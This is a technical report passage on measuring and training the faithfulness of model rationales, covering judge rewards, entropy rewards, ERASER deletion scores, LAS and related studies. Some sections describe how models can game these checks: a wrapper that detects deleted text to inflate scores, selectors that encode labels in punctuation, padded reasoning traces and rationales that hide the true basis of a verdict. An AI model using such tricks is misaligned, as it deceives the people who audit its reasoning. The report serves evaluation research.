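*Decision support* measures whether the established claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a fixed weight, and DeCert assumes the worst about any criterion the rationale leaves open. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale shows that A wins on the first two and does not mention the others. In the worst case B wins both of those, which leaves A ahead by

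0.30 + 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20.

The score is (1 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.60. If the rationale also shows that the responses are equally clear, A's lead rises to 0.35 and the score to 0.675.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three measures, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Sun and colleagues tested the scores by planting faults in 2,000 judgments. The overall score dropped for 89.5% of rationales with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. Omissions are harder to detect partly because the list of issues is itself incomplete. On 500 examples, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had identified. This is a serious weakness in measuring faithfulness, since an unfaithful rationale often leaves something out. Even a perfect list would contain only what *should*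 decide the comparison. When the question is whether a post is hateful, the list would omit an irrelevant cue such as the word "finna", even if that cue had affected the verdict.

### How DeCert builds its training pairs

For each comparison, Sun and colleagues sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked them by

(O + 0.5Q) / 1.5,

where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and Q is the overall rationale score. A correct verdict with the worst possible rationale scores 0.67, and a wrong verdict with the best possible one scores 0.33, so correctness always comes first. What happens next depends on the verdicts:

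- **Mixed verdicts:** the highest- and lowest-ranked judgments become a pair.
- **All correct:** the judgments with the best and worst rationales become a pair if their Q scores differ by more than 0.25.
- **All wrong:** the comparison is discarded.

This produced about 8,000 pairs. In about 3,000 of them, both judgments had the same correct verdict. The judges were first trained to imitate the highest-ranked judgments, then trained on the pairs with DPO.

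Accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 63.9% to 73.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 65.2% to 71.5% for Qwen3-8B. The judges also beat versions trained on the same data only to give correct verdicts. On RM-Bench, which tests judges on subtle differences between responses, Llama scored 67.0% against 63.3%, and Qwen scored 76.2% against 73.5%.

When Sun and colleagues added the same-verdict pairs to verdict-only training, the share of RM-Bench comparisons that Llama judged correctly in both orders of presentation rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. Some of the gain may come from having more training pairs, but these judges write the rationale before the verdict, so DPO on same-verdict pairs can also change the verdicts.

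That makes the light-travel example hard to interpret. If Qwen3-8B preferred response A because of its rounded speed of light, the rejected rationale was the faithful one, and DPO made it less likely. Training on this pair rewards the judge for writing about conversion errors, whether it still chooses responses for their presentation or starts basing its verdicts on those errors. In the second case, both the rationale and the basis for the verdict would improve.

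Tests that swapped the order of the two responses suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. Order should not affect which response is better, and a rationale is unlikely to give it as a reason. Before training, Llama chose the same response in both orders for 61.2% of HelpSteer3 comparisons. After training, it did so for 74.2%, and Qwen's figure rose from 67.9% to 81.4%, even though Sun and colleagues had not trained on swapped pairs. The verdicts therefore depended less on a cue that the rationales probably omitted, although order still changed about a quarter of Llama's verdicts.

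### Editing the evidence

To test whether the rationales depended on the evidence they cited, Sun and colleagues made small edits to one response in each of 1,000 comparisons, so that an important issue changed. They then measured how often the rationale updated its assessment of that issue and how often it repeated a claim that was no longer true:

| Judge | Rationale updated | Outdated claim repeated |
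|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.5% → 88.9% | 34.0% → 11.1% |
| Qwen | 87.2% → 93.4% | 30.5% → 7.3% |

The first two figures for Qwen add up to more than 100%, so some of its rationales must contain both a revised assessment and the old claim.

These large improvements show that the trained judges were not simply reciting stock reasons. But the test checks only whether the rationale follows the evidence, and a faithful rationale must also reflect what led to the verdict. Suppose an editor corrects the unit conversion in response B, so that both responses give 6.62 hours. A judge that had preferred A for its presentation would still prefer A, and its rationale could correctly stop mentioning the error. The rationale would pass the test even though the error had never affected the verdict.

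The edited-evidence test also needs the verdict recorded before and after each edit. If the rationale names one decisive fault and the verdict stays the same when that fault is removed, the rationale probably overstated the fault's importance. A single unchanged verdict does not prove this, because the judge may have had several sufficient reasons. RewardExplainer's edits address this part of the problem. Sun and colleagues caution that their analyses do not establish faithfulness, and this caveat applies to the edited-evidence test too.

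### Certainty as a sign of good reasoning

In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to score a model's reasoning about hateful memes without comparing it to a reference or checking its claims. The model reads an image with its caption, writes an explanation and then gives a verdict. They assume that good reasoning leads to a clear and correct verdict, while poor reasoning leads to an uncertain one.

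*Conditional decision entropy* measures how unsure the model is about the verdict d once it has the input x and its own explanation e:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ P(d | e, x) log P(d | e, x),

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With two verdicts and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50%, 0.5 when one has 89%, and 0.1 when one has 98.7%. To evaluate a model, Mei and colleagues average the entropy over 16 explanations for each meme.

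The entropy also contributes to the training reward, in addition to one point for a correct verdict and one for the correct format. With the standard settings, the contribution is:

| Verdict | Entropy 0.1 or less | Entropy 0.3 | Entropy 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The reward thus favours confidence when the model is right and doubt when it is wrong. None of these numbers depends directly on the explanation's content.

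The full method also teaches the model a written moderation policy, then trains it to identify attack types and targets before training it to decide whether a meme is hateful. The table shows the effect of adding each part for a 7-billion-parameter model on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset. F1 measures classification performance, and GPT-4o mini rated the explanations from 0 to 10 by comparing them with human ones.

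| Training | F1 | Explanation rating | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| With policy manual | 75.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| With detailed categories first | 78.4 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| With entropy reward | 81.1 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

Across all the systems, with three runs of each, entropy and explanation rating had a correlation of −0.78. Systems whose verdicts had lower entropy after the explanation tended to write explanations closer to human ones. But each of the 60 data points is an average for a whole system, so the correlation does not show that lower entropy marks the better of two explanations from the same model. Better training could improve entropy and ratings independently. The ratings also depend partly on the verdicts, because GPT-4o mini, which rated the explanations, was given the model's verdict, and all the memes in the rated set were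 hateful. A model that called one of them harmless could hardly give an explanation that matched the human reference.

People also judged the explanations and found that the verdict followed from the explanation in 100% of cases, compared with 96% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Average helpfulness, which concerns how well the explanation accounts for the meme, rose from 1.6 to 2.2 out of 4. Some explanations were still strange. For a picture of dogs captioned "a group of men", the model correctly answered "hateful", but it explained that the meme used a derogatory term, which the caption doesn't contain, and that showing men as dogs was an example of "speciesism".

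### Why a decisive verdict may owe nothing to the explanation

Low entropy can mean that the explanation determined the verdict, or that the model had already reached the verdict from the input before writing anything. The formula includes both the explanation e and the input x, so in the second case entropy will be low whatever the explanation says.

Suppose two moderation models each condemn the taunt in the Eastside post in half of their explanations and call it banter in the other half. The first model answers "hateful" with 99% probability after either explanation, because it reacts to the word "finna". The second answers "hateful" with 99% probability after condemning the taunt and 1% after calling it banter. Both models have a conditional decision entropy of 0.08 bits.

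The difference appears when the verdicts are averaged over the explanations. The first model calls the post hateful 99% of the time overall, so its uncertainty without a particular explanation is also 0.08 bits. The second does so 50% of the time, which is 1 bit. The explanation's contribution is

H(d | x) − H(d | e, x),

or 0 bits for the first model and 0.92 for the second. A developer who already has the 16 sampled explanations and their verdict probabilities can calculate this at little extra cost. If all the explanations point the same way, the result will be close to zero even for a model that depends on them, so she should also insert an explanation for the opposite verdict and see whether the model follows it.

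Mei and colleagues' figures are consistent with a model that has become more confident in general. Most of the fall in entropy, from 0.263 to 0.056, came before they added the entropy reward. After the full training, average entropy was 0.019 for correct verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones. The model was less certain when wrong, as intended, but its average entropy was still well below the 0.1 threshold for high confidence. Entropy alone does not show whether the model reached those wrong verdicts through its explanations or decided on them as soon as it saw the input.

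### Rewarding similarity to a reference explanation

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, reward explanations of memes for resembling a reference. Their model first writes a private reasoning trace, then the label, then an explanation for the user. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, and people checked them. The total reward is a weighted sum:

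| Part of the output | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct format | 0.35 |
| Correct label | 0.35 |
| Similarity of the explanation to the reference | 0.12 |
| Sufficient length of the reasoning trace | 0.10 |
| Suitable length of the explanation | 0.08 |

In experiments by Kmainasi and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Hateful Memes to 82.0%, from 79.2% for the best model trained only to imitate examples. METEOR, which compares the words of the generated explanation with those of a reference explanation, rose from 0.50 to 0.52. The model writes its explanation after the label, so the explanation's wording cannot have affected that label. Kmainasi and colleagues say their similarity scores do not directly indicate whether the reasoning is faithful or logically valid.

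A reward for longer reasoning traces was added because the traces had started to disappear. Without it, especially on a dataset of Arabic memes, outputs became shorter during training while the reward kept rising, and some traces ended up empty. A trace that can vanish without reducing the reward was probably contributing little to the label. Restoring the length modestly raised the average F1 over the four Arabic classes, from 0.577 to 0.597. But the length reward doesn't measure content, so a model could also earn it with padding.

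Mei and colleagues reward a model for answering decisively after its explanation, while Kmainasi and colleagues reward the wording of an explanation written after the answer. A moderation model that always flags text containing "finna" could score well on both rewards, because it would answer decisively and could copy the reference explanation's wording about demeaning language.

### Adding the rewards or multiplying them

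The two meme systems add their rewards, while Wang et al. and Lai et al. multiply theirs, a difference that matters most when the verdict is wrong.

When the rationale's reward is added to the verdict's, a rationale still earns something after a wrong verdict. In Kmainasi and colleagues' system, the reference rationale explains the correct label. If the model wrongly calls a harmless meme hateful, a rationale explaining why the meme is harmless earns more than one defending the verdict. The similarity reward therefore works against label consistency whenever the model makes a mistake. The label has a larger weight (0.35) than the three rewards for similarity and length combined (0.30), but this doesn't remove the incentive to contradict a wrong label.

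Multiplication removes it, because a wrong verdict earns zero whatever the rationale, but the model then learns little about explaining its mistakes. If every sampled verdict on a difficult post is wrong, all the rewards are zero and training favors none of the rationales over the others. DeCert has the same problem, since it discards comparisons on which all the judgments are wrong. An auditor looking for bias would be most interested in the rationales for these cases.

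Multiplying also rewards good rationales for appearing alongside correct verdicts. If O is 1 for a correct verdict and Q is the quality of the rationale, the average of the product is

E[OQ] = E[O] × E[Q] + Cov(O, Q).

The covariance is positive when good rationales tend to accompany correct verdicts. The average of a weighted sum has no covariance term. For example, two judges might each give a correct verdict (O = 1) in 80% of cases and a good rationale (Q = 1) in 50%, where each score is 0 otherwise. The first writes all its good rationales for correct verdicts. The second writes them for all its wrong verdicts (20% of cases) and some of its correct ones (30% of cases). The added reward O + 0.5Q averages 1.05 for both judges, but the multiplied reward O × Q averages 0.50 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

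Good reasons may accompany a correct verdict without having caused it. If the reward multiplies the rationale's score by the verdict's, the correct verdict earns at least as much as the wrong one after any given rationale, even one that supports the wrong response. The reward therefore favors verdicts that follow from the judge's reasons only when following them helps the judge to be correct.

The all-or-nothing reward used by Lai and colleagues also discourages candid rationales. If a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response because of its bullet points, and its rationale says so, it gets zero, the same as for a wrong verdict. It can get the full point by learning to judge sympathy, or by writing about sympathy while still basing its verdict on bullet points.

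## Testing highlighted evidence by deleting it

The rewards for judges and meme classifiers depend on the text of a rationale or on how confident the model is after writing it. Extractive rationales, which highlight words in the input, allow a more direct check of faithfulness. If the highlighted words led to the verdict, deleting them should make the verdict less likely, and keeping only those words should preserve it.

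### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark around this check. They put seven existing datasets into one format, with a label for each text and the words or sentences that people had highlighted as evidence for it:

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Annotator agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome | 4,761 | Not measured |
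| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a commonsense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, or neither | 16 | 0.74 |

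A κ of 1 means annotators highlighted the same words, and 0 means they agreed no more than they would by chance. People often highlight just enough evidence to justify a label, so a model can rely on a genuine clue that nobody marked. For three of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected fuller highlights on some or all of the test texts.

They score plausibility, meaning agreement with people, separately from faithfulness. When a model gives every word an importance score, they measure plausibility by the area under the precision–recall curve. On a scale of 0 to 100, this area is 100 if every word that people highlighted ranks above every word they didn't. Calculating it requires no access to the classifier.

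### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two faithfulness scores do require the classifier. For a verdict v, a text x and a highlight r, they are

comprehensiveness = P(v | x) − P(v | x without r)

sufficiency = P(v | x) − P(v | r alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that deleting the highlight reduced support for the verdict. Sufficiency has a confusing name, since a *low* score is better. A low score means the highlight alone supports the verdict almost as strongly as the full text does.

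Suppose a later version of the moderation model relies mainly on dialect and gives the Eastside post a 0.90 probability of being hateful. It first highlights "Them" and "finna". The developer then trains the highlights on quality ratings, and the model highlights the taunt instead, with the same verdict:

| Highlight | Full post | Without highlight | Highlight alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
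|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Them", "finna" | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| "cry all the way home" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The second highlight has decoupled from the verdict. Deleting it changes almost nothing, and the classifier wouldn't flag the post based on it alone. It also has more words than the first, which should have helped its sufficiency score, because a highlight covering the whole post gets a perfect 0. Testers should normally compare highlights of the same length.

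DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over several lengths, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by importance. If C₁₀ is the comprehensiveness of the top 10%, the usual average is

(C₁ + C₅ + C₁₀ + C₂₀ + C₅₀) / 5,

and likewise for sufficiency. This avoids choosing one arbitrary length, but it is better suited to long texts. In the nine-word Eastside post, the first three percentages each come to less than one word.

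Even the average treats all the words in a given highlight alike. *Noiser* (2025) instead uses "soft" versions of both scores, which randomly blank out parts of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's importance.

### What the first results showed

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of highlighting words for the same classifier. One used the classifier's attention weights, another used LIME, and a third assigned importance at random. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores below are averages over the different highlight lengths:

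| Highlights | Match with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, attention | 41.7 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Movie Reviews, LIME | 28.0 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Movie Reviews, random | 25.9 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| MultiRC, attention | 24.4 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| MultiRC, LIME | 20.8 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| MultiRC, random | 18.6 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

On both datasets, attention matched people's highlights better, so a quality reward based on those highlights would have scored attention higher, but LIME found words that mattered more to the classifier. On MultiRC, deleting the words with the most attention had hardly more effect than deleting random ones. On e-SNLI, however, LIME did better on all three measures, so the more plausible rationales are sometimes also the more faithful ones.

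LIME has an advantage here, because it also works by hiding words, so a deletion test checks its highlights by much the same procedure.

### When the two scores disagree

A highlight can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose "Them" and "finna" are each nearly enough to get the Eastside post flagged. "Finna" alone gives a probability of 0.85, but deleting it lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, because "Them" is still there. "Cry" alone gives 0.40, and deleting it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80. So "finna" has the better sufficiency score (0.05 against 0.50), and "cry" has the better comprehensiveness score (0.10 against 0.02).

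Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common scores: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and *infidelity*. Infidelity uses a numerical weight for each input feature to predict how the classifier's output will respond to small changes, then averages the squared errors. They argue that testers must justify their choice of score by the explanation's purpose. An author who wants to know whether her post would have stayed up without certain words needs something like comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is more useful to a moderator who reads only the highlight. A developer looking for decoupling should report both, because worse results on both are harder to attribute to the choice of score.

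### Testing a written reason

A free-text rationale doesn't list words to delete, so someone first has to map its claims to words in the input. For example, "The post demeans a group of people and takes pleasure in their distress" might map to "Eastside fans" and "cry". If the hate score stays high without those words, the rationale has probably left out something important.

The mapping loses most of what the sentence means. "The post mocks the fans' distress" and "The post sympathises with the fans' distress" map to the same words and get the same scores, although only one supports the verdict. Background knowledge, as in the hamburger rationale, may have no counterpart in the input. A reason based on something missing, such as "The post contains no threat," has none. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), treats deletion scores as unsuitable for natural-language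 explanations altogether. That seems too strong if the aim is only to check whether a rationale points to influential words. But a good score can't show that the rationale's claims about those words are right.

The mapping can also bias the result. A generous mapper might decide that "demeans" refers to the whole post, which guarantees a good score. To limit this bias, the person or model doing the mapping shouldn't know the classifier's probabilities or whether a rationale comes from before or after tuning. The e-SNLI annotators highlighted words before writing their explanations, so their data could help train or check an automatic mapper. CC-SHAP, one of seven measures that *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) compares, needs no mapping, but it measures which words influenced the explanation rather than which words the explanation cites.

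### Deleted text is strange text

Deleting words can leave fragments unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the probability drops, the highlight may have mattered, or the classifier may simply be reacting to broken text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly this can distort the scores. They wrapped a classifier in a second model trained to recognise three kinds of input:

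- **An original text:** the wrapper passes it to the classifier and returns the normal verdict.
- **A highlight alone:** the wrapper returns the original verdict with 100% confidence.
- **A text without its highlight:** the wrapper gives the original verdict a probability of 0.

On Movie Reviews, adding the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. For random highlights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper. The verdicts and highlights on ordinary reviews did not change, so none of the improvement came from better explanations.

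The experiment shows that deletion scores can improve for the wrong reason once they become a training target. It doesn't show that ordinary classifiers behave this way, and no honest developer would build such a wrapper.

Remove-and-retrain lets the model adapt to the gaps, but as Hsia and colleagues object, the retrained model is no longer the one the tester wanted to explain. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes adding randomly masked texts to the original training data, so that the model learns to handle incomplete inputs from the start. This suits a developer who can plan ahead. An auditor given a finished model can instead replace words with natural alternatives, as the engineer did with "about to", and compare every highlight with random ones of the same length. This comparison shows how much of the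 drop comes from damage to the text in general, though it wouldn't have exposed the wrapper.

### Scores depend on confidence

Deleting a highlight can't lower a verdict's probability by more than its starting value, so tuning that makes a classifier more confident can change the scores even if the highlights are no better. Suppose deleting a highlight lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30 before tuning, and from 0.90 to 0.45 afterwards. The deletion halves the probability both times, but comprehensiveness rises from 0.30 to 0.45.

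One correction is to divide each drop by the drop from deleting every word. If the moderation model gives a blank post a hate probability of 0.20, deleting every word of the Eastside post lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.20, a drop of 0.70. Deleting the dialect highlight lowers it by 0.55, which is 79% of the full drop, and deleting the taunt lowers it by 0.05, which is 7%.

The correction doesn't help when the model would give a blank post the same verdict. A model that calls a blank post "not hateful" with 95% probability will usually stay confident about a harmless post whatever the tester deletes, because it bases that verdict on the absence of anything hateful. Scores for the two labels need to be reported separately, or a change in how often the model gives each verdict could look like a change in faithfulness.

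### Select-then-predict models

In a select-then-predict model, a selector picks words from the text and a predictor receives only those words. This seems to make the deletion test unnecessary. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as inherently faithful because we know exactly which words the predictor used, and they score only the models' agreement with people.

As in any pipeline, the guarantee doesn't cover the first step. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that highlights a full stop when the verdict should be positive and a comma when it should be negative. The predictor only has to learn this code, so sufficiency is perfect, but the highlight gives no evidence about the review. A more natural-looking code would be harder to notice, such as highlighting "fans" when the selector has detected a dialect word and "home" when it hasn't.

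EVAL-X is designed to detect such codes. It trains an independent model on randomly masked texts and measures how well that model predicts the correct label from the highlights. Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that still achieved the best possible scores.

Select-then-predict models can also fail without any secret code. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) trained two of them to select the words that people had highlighted. The predictors relied on the selected words by design, and on CoS-E the models' sufficiency scores were close to perfect, at 0.013 and 0.000. But their accuracy was about 20%, compared with 64% for an ordinary classifier.

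One of these models also labelled the review "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" *positive*, although its highlights closely resembled the human ones. Five raters all gave its highlight the lowest score, 1 out of 5, for how well it fitted that verdict. The same rationale would have scored well in a comparison with human highlights, because people had highlighted the review to support the correct label.

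### Training highlights to match human ones

Chan and colleagues also ran an experiment close to this report's question, using rationales made of words highlighted in the text. They trained one language model to classify texts, using only labels, and a separate one, the extractor, to imitate human highlights. The extractor learned nothing about how the classifier reached its verdicts. The table compares the extractor with integrated gradients, a standard method that calculates each word's importance from the classifier itself.

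| Dataset | Match with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 49.9 → 84.4 | 0.119 → 0.142 | 0.258 → 0.255 | 93.8 → 94.9 |
| Movie Reviews | 8.9 → 94.3 | 0.134 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.238 | 95.3 → 95.8 |
| CoS-E | 40.1 → 76.1 | 0.216 → 0.180 | 0.378 → 0.390 | 63.6 → 64.1 |
| MultiRC | 18.7 → 71.8 | 0.162 → 0.127 | 0.222 → 0.322 | 69.8 → 69.9 |
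| e-SNLI | 47.8 → 87.9 | 0.308 → 0.311 | 0.414 → 0.371 | 90.8 → 90.8 |

The highlights became far more plausible on every dataset, but both faithfulness scores got worse on three of the five. The clearest loss was on Movie Reviews, where the highlights matched human ones almost perfectly but deleting them barely affected the verdict. Long reviews repeat their opinions, so any one passage matters less, but deleting the highlights from integrated gradients had a larger effect even though they covered the same share of the text. The loss in comprehensiveness on MultiRC is within the variation between runs.

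On SST and e-SNLI, the imitated highlights were about as faithful as the calculated ones, or slightly more so. This comparison favors the imitated highlights, because Chan and colleagues used a fast, rough version of integrated gradients with only three steps. With 50 steps on SST, integrated gradients reached a comprehensiveness of 0.265, nearly double the imitating extractor's, and its match with human highlights rose from 49.9 to 57.7. For this classifier, the more faithful highlights were thus also more plausible, as we would expect if it mostly relied on sensible words.

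These comparisons are between methods, not checkpoints, so they don't measure decoupling directly, but they do show what imitation alone can achieve. An extractor that has no information about the classifier is faithful only as far as the classifier happens to use the words people would choose.

### Changing the classifier to fit the highlights

Chan and colleagues then added comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the training. Both scores improved on all five datasets compared with the imitating extractor. On SST, comprehensiveness rose from 0.142 to 0.319. Agreement with human highlights changed by less than two points, and accuracy or F1 fell by at most 2.4 points. Here the deletion scores trained only the classifier, while human highlights trained the extractor, so the highlights stayed much the same and the classifier changed to fit them.

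That could be a real improvement, if the verdicts now depend on evidence that people recognise. Or the classifier may have learned to lose confidence whenever someone deletes a highlight, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper does. Another of Chan and colleagues' experiments on SST gives some reason to suspect this. They trained classifiers to be faithful to several fixed sets of highlights, including the inverse of the human set. Comprehensiveness was 0.242 for the inverse highlights and 0.232 for the human ones, with accuracy above 93% for both. Sufficiency, where lower is better, did favour the human highlights, at 0.249 against 0.357. Training can apparently produce a respectable comprehensiveness score even for words that people consider irrelevant, so a model trained on deletion scores needs a different test afterwards.

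Resck and colleagues also changed the classifier, adding a second objective that rewards it for recognising the correct label from human highlights alone and penalises it for doing so from random words. They then used LIME to produce highlights explaining the resulting classifier. They did not train the classifier on comprehensiveness, and they did not train LIME. For each combination of model and dataset, they varied the weight of the two objectives and chose a good compromise by hand. The table shows the changes from ordinary training, in percentage points for the first two columns. TF-IDF is a simple classifier based on word counts, and TSE is a set of tweets labelled by sentiment.

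| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Match with people | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain, BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain, TF-IDF | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Movie Reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Movie Reviews, BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
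| Movie Reviews, TF-IDF | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| TSE, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| TSE, BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| TSE, TF-IDF | +0.24 | +0.40 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Only the word-count model on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, got much worse when its highlights became more plausible. Sufficiency improved in seven cases, but the new objective trains the classifier on highlights alone, which is nearly what sufficiency measures. Comprehensiveness, which the objective does not train for, fell slightly in six. With the larger BERT-Large on HateXplain, however, comprehensiveness improved, as did sufficiency and the match with people's highlights, while accuracy fell by 0.73 points. All these gains may be somewhat overstated, because Resck and colleagues chose the compromises using results on the test data.

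Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to pursuing plausibility, because an explainer trained to convince people may justify decisions falsely. Resck and colleagues reply that only their classifier learns from human highlights, not their explainer, so a more plausible explanation should mean that the classifier has started to use more sensible evidence. This argument is sound as long as LIME describes the classifier accurately. It would not apply to the imitating extractor in *UNIREX*, whose highlights could improve without any change in the classifier.

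### Training both parts together

In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) connected the extractor to the classifier so that the classifier's errors also train the extractor. They trained both parts on labels, human highlights and deletion scores. Compared with the same system trained on labels alone, accuracy on e-SNLI barely changed, from 90.5% to 90.3%, while the match with human highlights rose from 21.1 to 86.9. The deletion scores also improved, with comprehensiveness rising from 0.243 to 0.329 and sufficiency falling from 0.205 to 0.059, but again, the system was trained on those scores. On CoS-E, they found a slight trade-off, in which settings that made the highlights more plausible tended to make them less faithful.

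A version trained on labels and human highlights, but not on the deletion scores, is more informative about decoupling. Its faithfulness on e-SNLI was 0.72 on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, compared with 0.48 for Chan and colleagues' imitating extractor. Human highlights did less harm to faithfulness when the extractor also learned from the classifier's errors.

The fully trained system's highlights were still less faithful when its verdicts were wrong. Average sufficiency was 0.049 for correct verdicts and 0.157 for wrong ones, so the highlights alone supported the wrong verdicts less well. Most verdicts were correct, so the overall average hides much of this gap. A developer who wants to use highlights to find out why the classifier fails should calculate the scores separately for its errors.

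## Testing whether a rationale helps predict the verdict

Deletion tests suit highlighted rationales better than written ones. To test a written rationale, a tester can show it to a simulator, either a person or another model, that doesn't know the verdict and ask it to predict what the classifier decided. A classifier is *simulatable* to the extent that a simulator can predict its verdicts. If a rationale reports what led to the verdict, it should make the prediction easier.

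However, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the rationale helped. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that the simulator may guess the verdict from the post alone, or the rationale may give the verdict away, which they call *leakage*. The rationale "This post is hateful" leaks the verdict completely and explains nothing. But most good reasons leak too, since someone who has never seen the post could guess "hateful" from "demeans a group of people". Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. They therefore control for leakage without treating it as a fault.

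### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Their score, LAS, takes six steps to calculate:

1. Run the classifier on a set of inputs and save its verdicts and rationales.
2. Train a simulator to predict those verdicts, including the wrong ones, from the input and rationale together. Hide the input in some training examples and the rationale in others, so that the simulator learns to manage with either.
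3. On new examples, record whether the simulator predicts the verdict from both texts, from the input alone, and from the rationale alone.
4. Put an example in the leaking group if the rationale alone was enough, and in the non-leaking group if it wasn't.
5. In each group, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
6. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

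The simulator's target is the model's own verdict, so a rationale can score well even when that verdict is wrong. MaRio's consistency reward used the correct answer instead.

When step 2 didn't hide parts of the input, the simulators relied too heavily on the rationales and predicted poorly from the input alone, which would have exaggerated the benefit of adding a rationale.

Suppose a tester calculates LAS for the moderation model on 1,000 posts:

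| Group | Posts | Correct from post alone | Correct with rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-leaking | 200 | 130 (65%) | 120 (60%) | −5.0 points |
| Leaking | 800 | 680 (85%) | 780 (97.5%) | +12.5 points |
| All posts | 1,000 | 810 (81%) | 900 (90%) | +9.0 points |

LAS is (−5.0 + 12.5) / 2 = 3.75 points, less than half the plain gain of 9.0. The rationales helped when they revealed the verdict and hurt slightly when they didn't. LAS weights the two groups equally, so each non-leaking post counts four times as much as a leaking one.

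### Four ways of producing the rationale

Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare four designs built from T5 models, on SNLI and on CommonsenseQA, the question set for which CoS-E supplies explanations. The designs differ in whether one model does both jobs, and in whether the rationale is for a particular label:

| Source of the rationales | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: simulator accuracy |
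|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, writing without a label | −15.83 | 93.72% | −7.07 | 81.05% |
| Shared model, writing for its predicted label | 4.34 | 99.97% | −1.31 | 92.31% |
| Separate writer without a label, whose text the classifier then reads | 0.55 | 93.87% | 3.76 | 82.21% |
| Separate writer with one rationale per possible label, from which the classifier chooses | 6.74 | 99.84% | 10.32 | 88.53% |
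| People | 4.31 | 98.36% | 14.73 | 90.11% |

Writing rationales for a particular label improved LAS in every comparison, and the best design came close to the human scores. When the shared model wrote without a label, its non-leaking rationales tended to mislead the simulator. No design had a statistically significant effect on the classifier's accuracy.

The simulator's accuracy alone would have given a different ranking. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was highest for the shared model that wrote rationales for its predicted label, higher even than for people. But most of that model's rationales revealed the answer, and its LAS was slightly negative.

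A false rationale can get a high score. One question was where John found his old water hose, which was near his car. The model answered "garage" and explained that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This explanation is false, but it changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, so the example got the maximum score.

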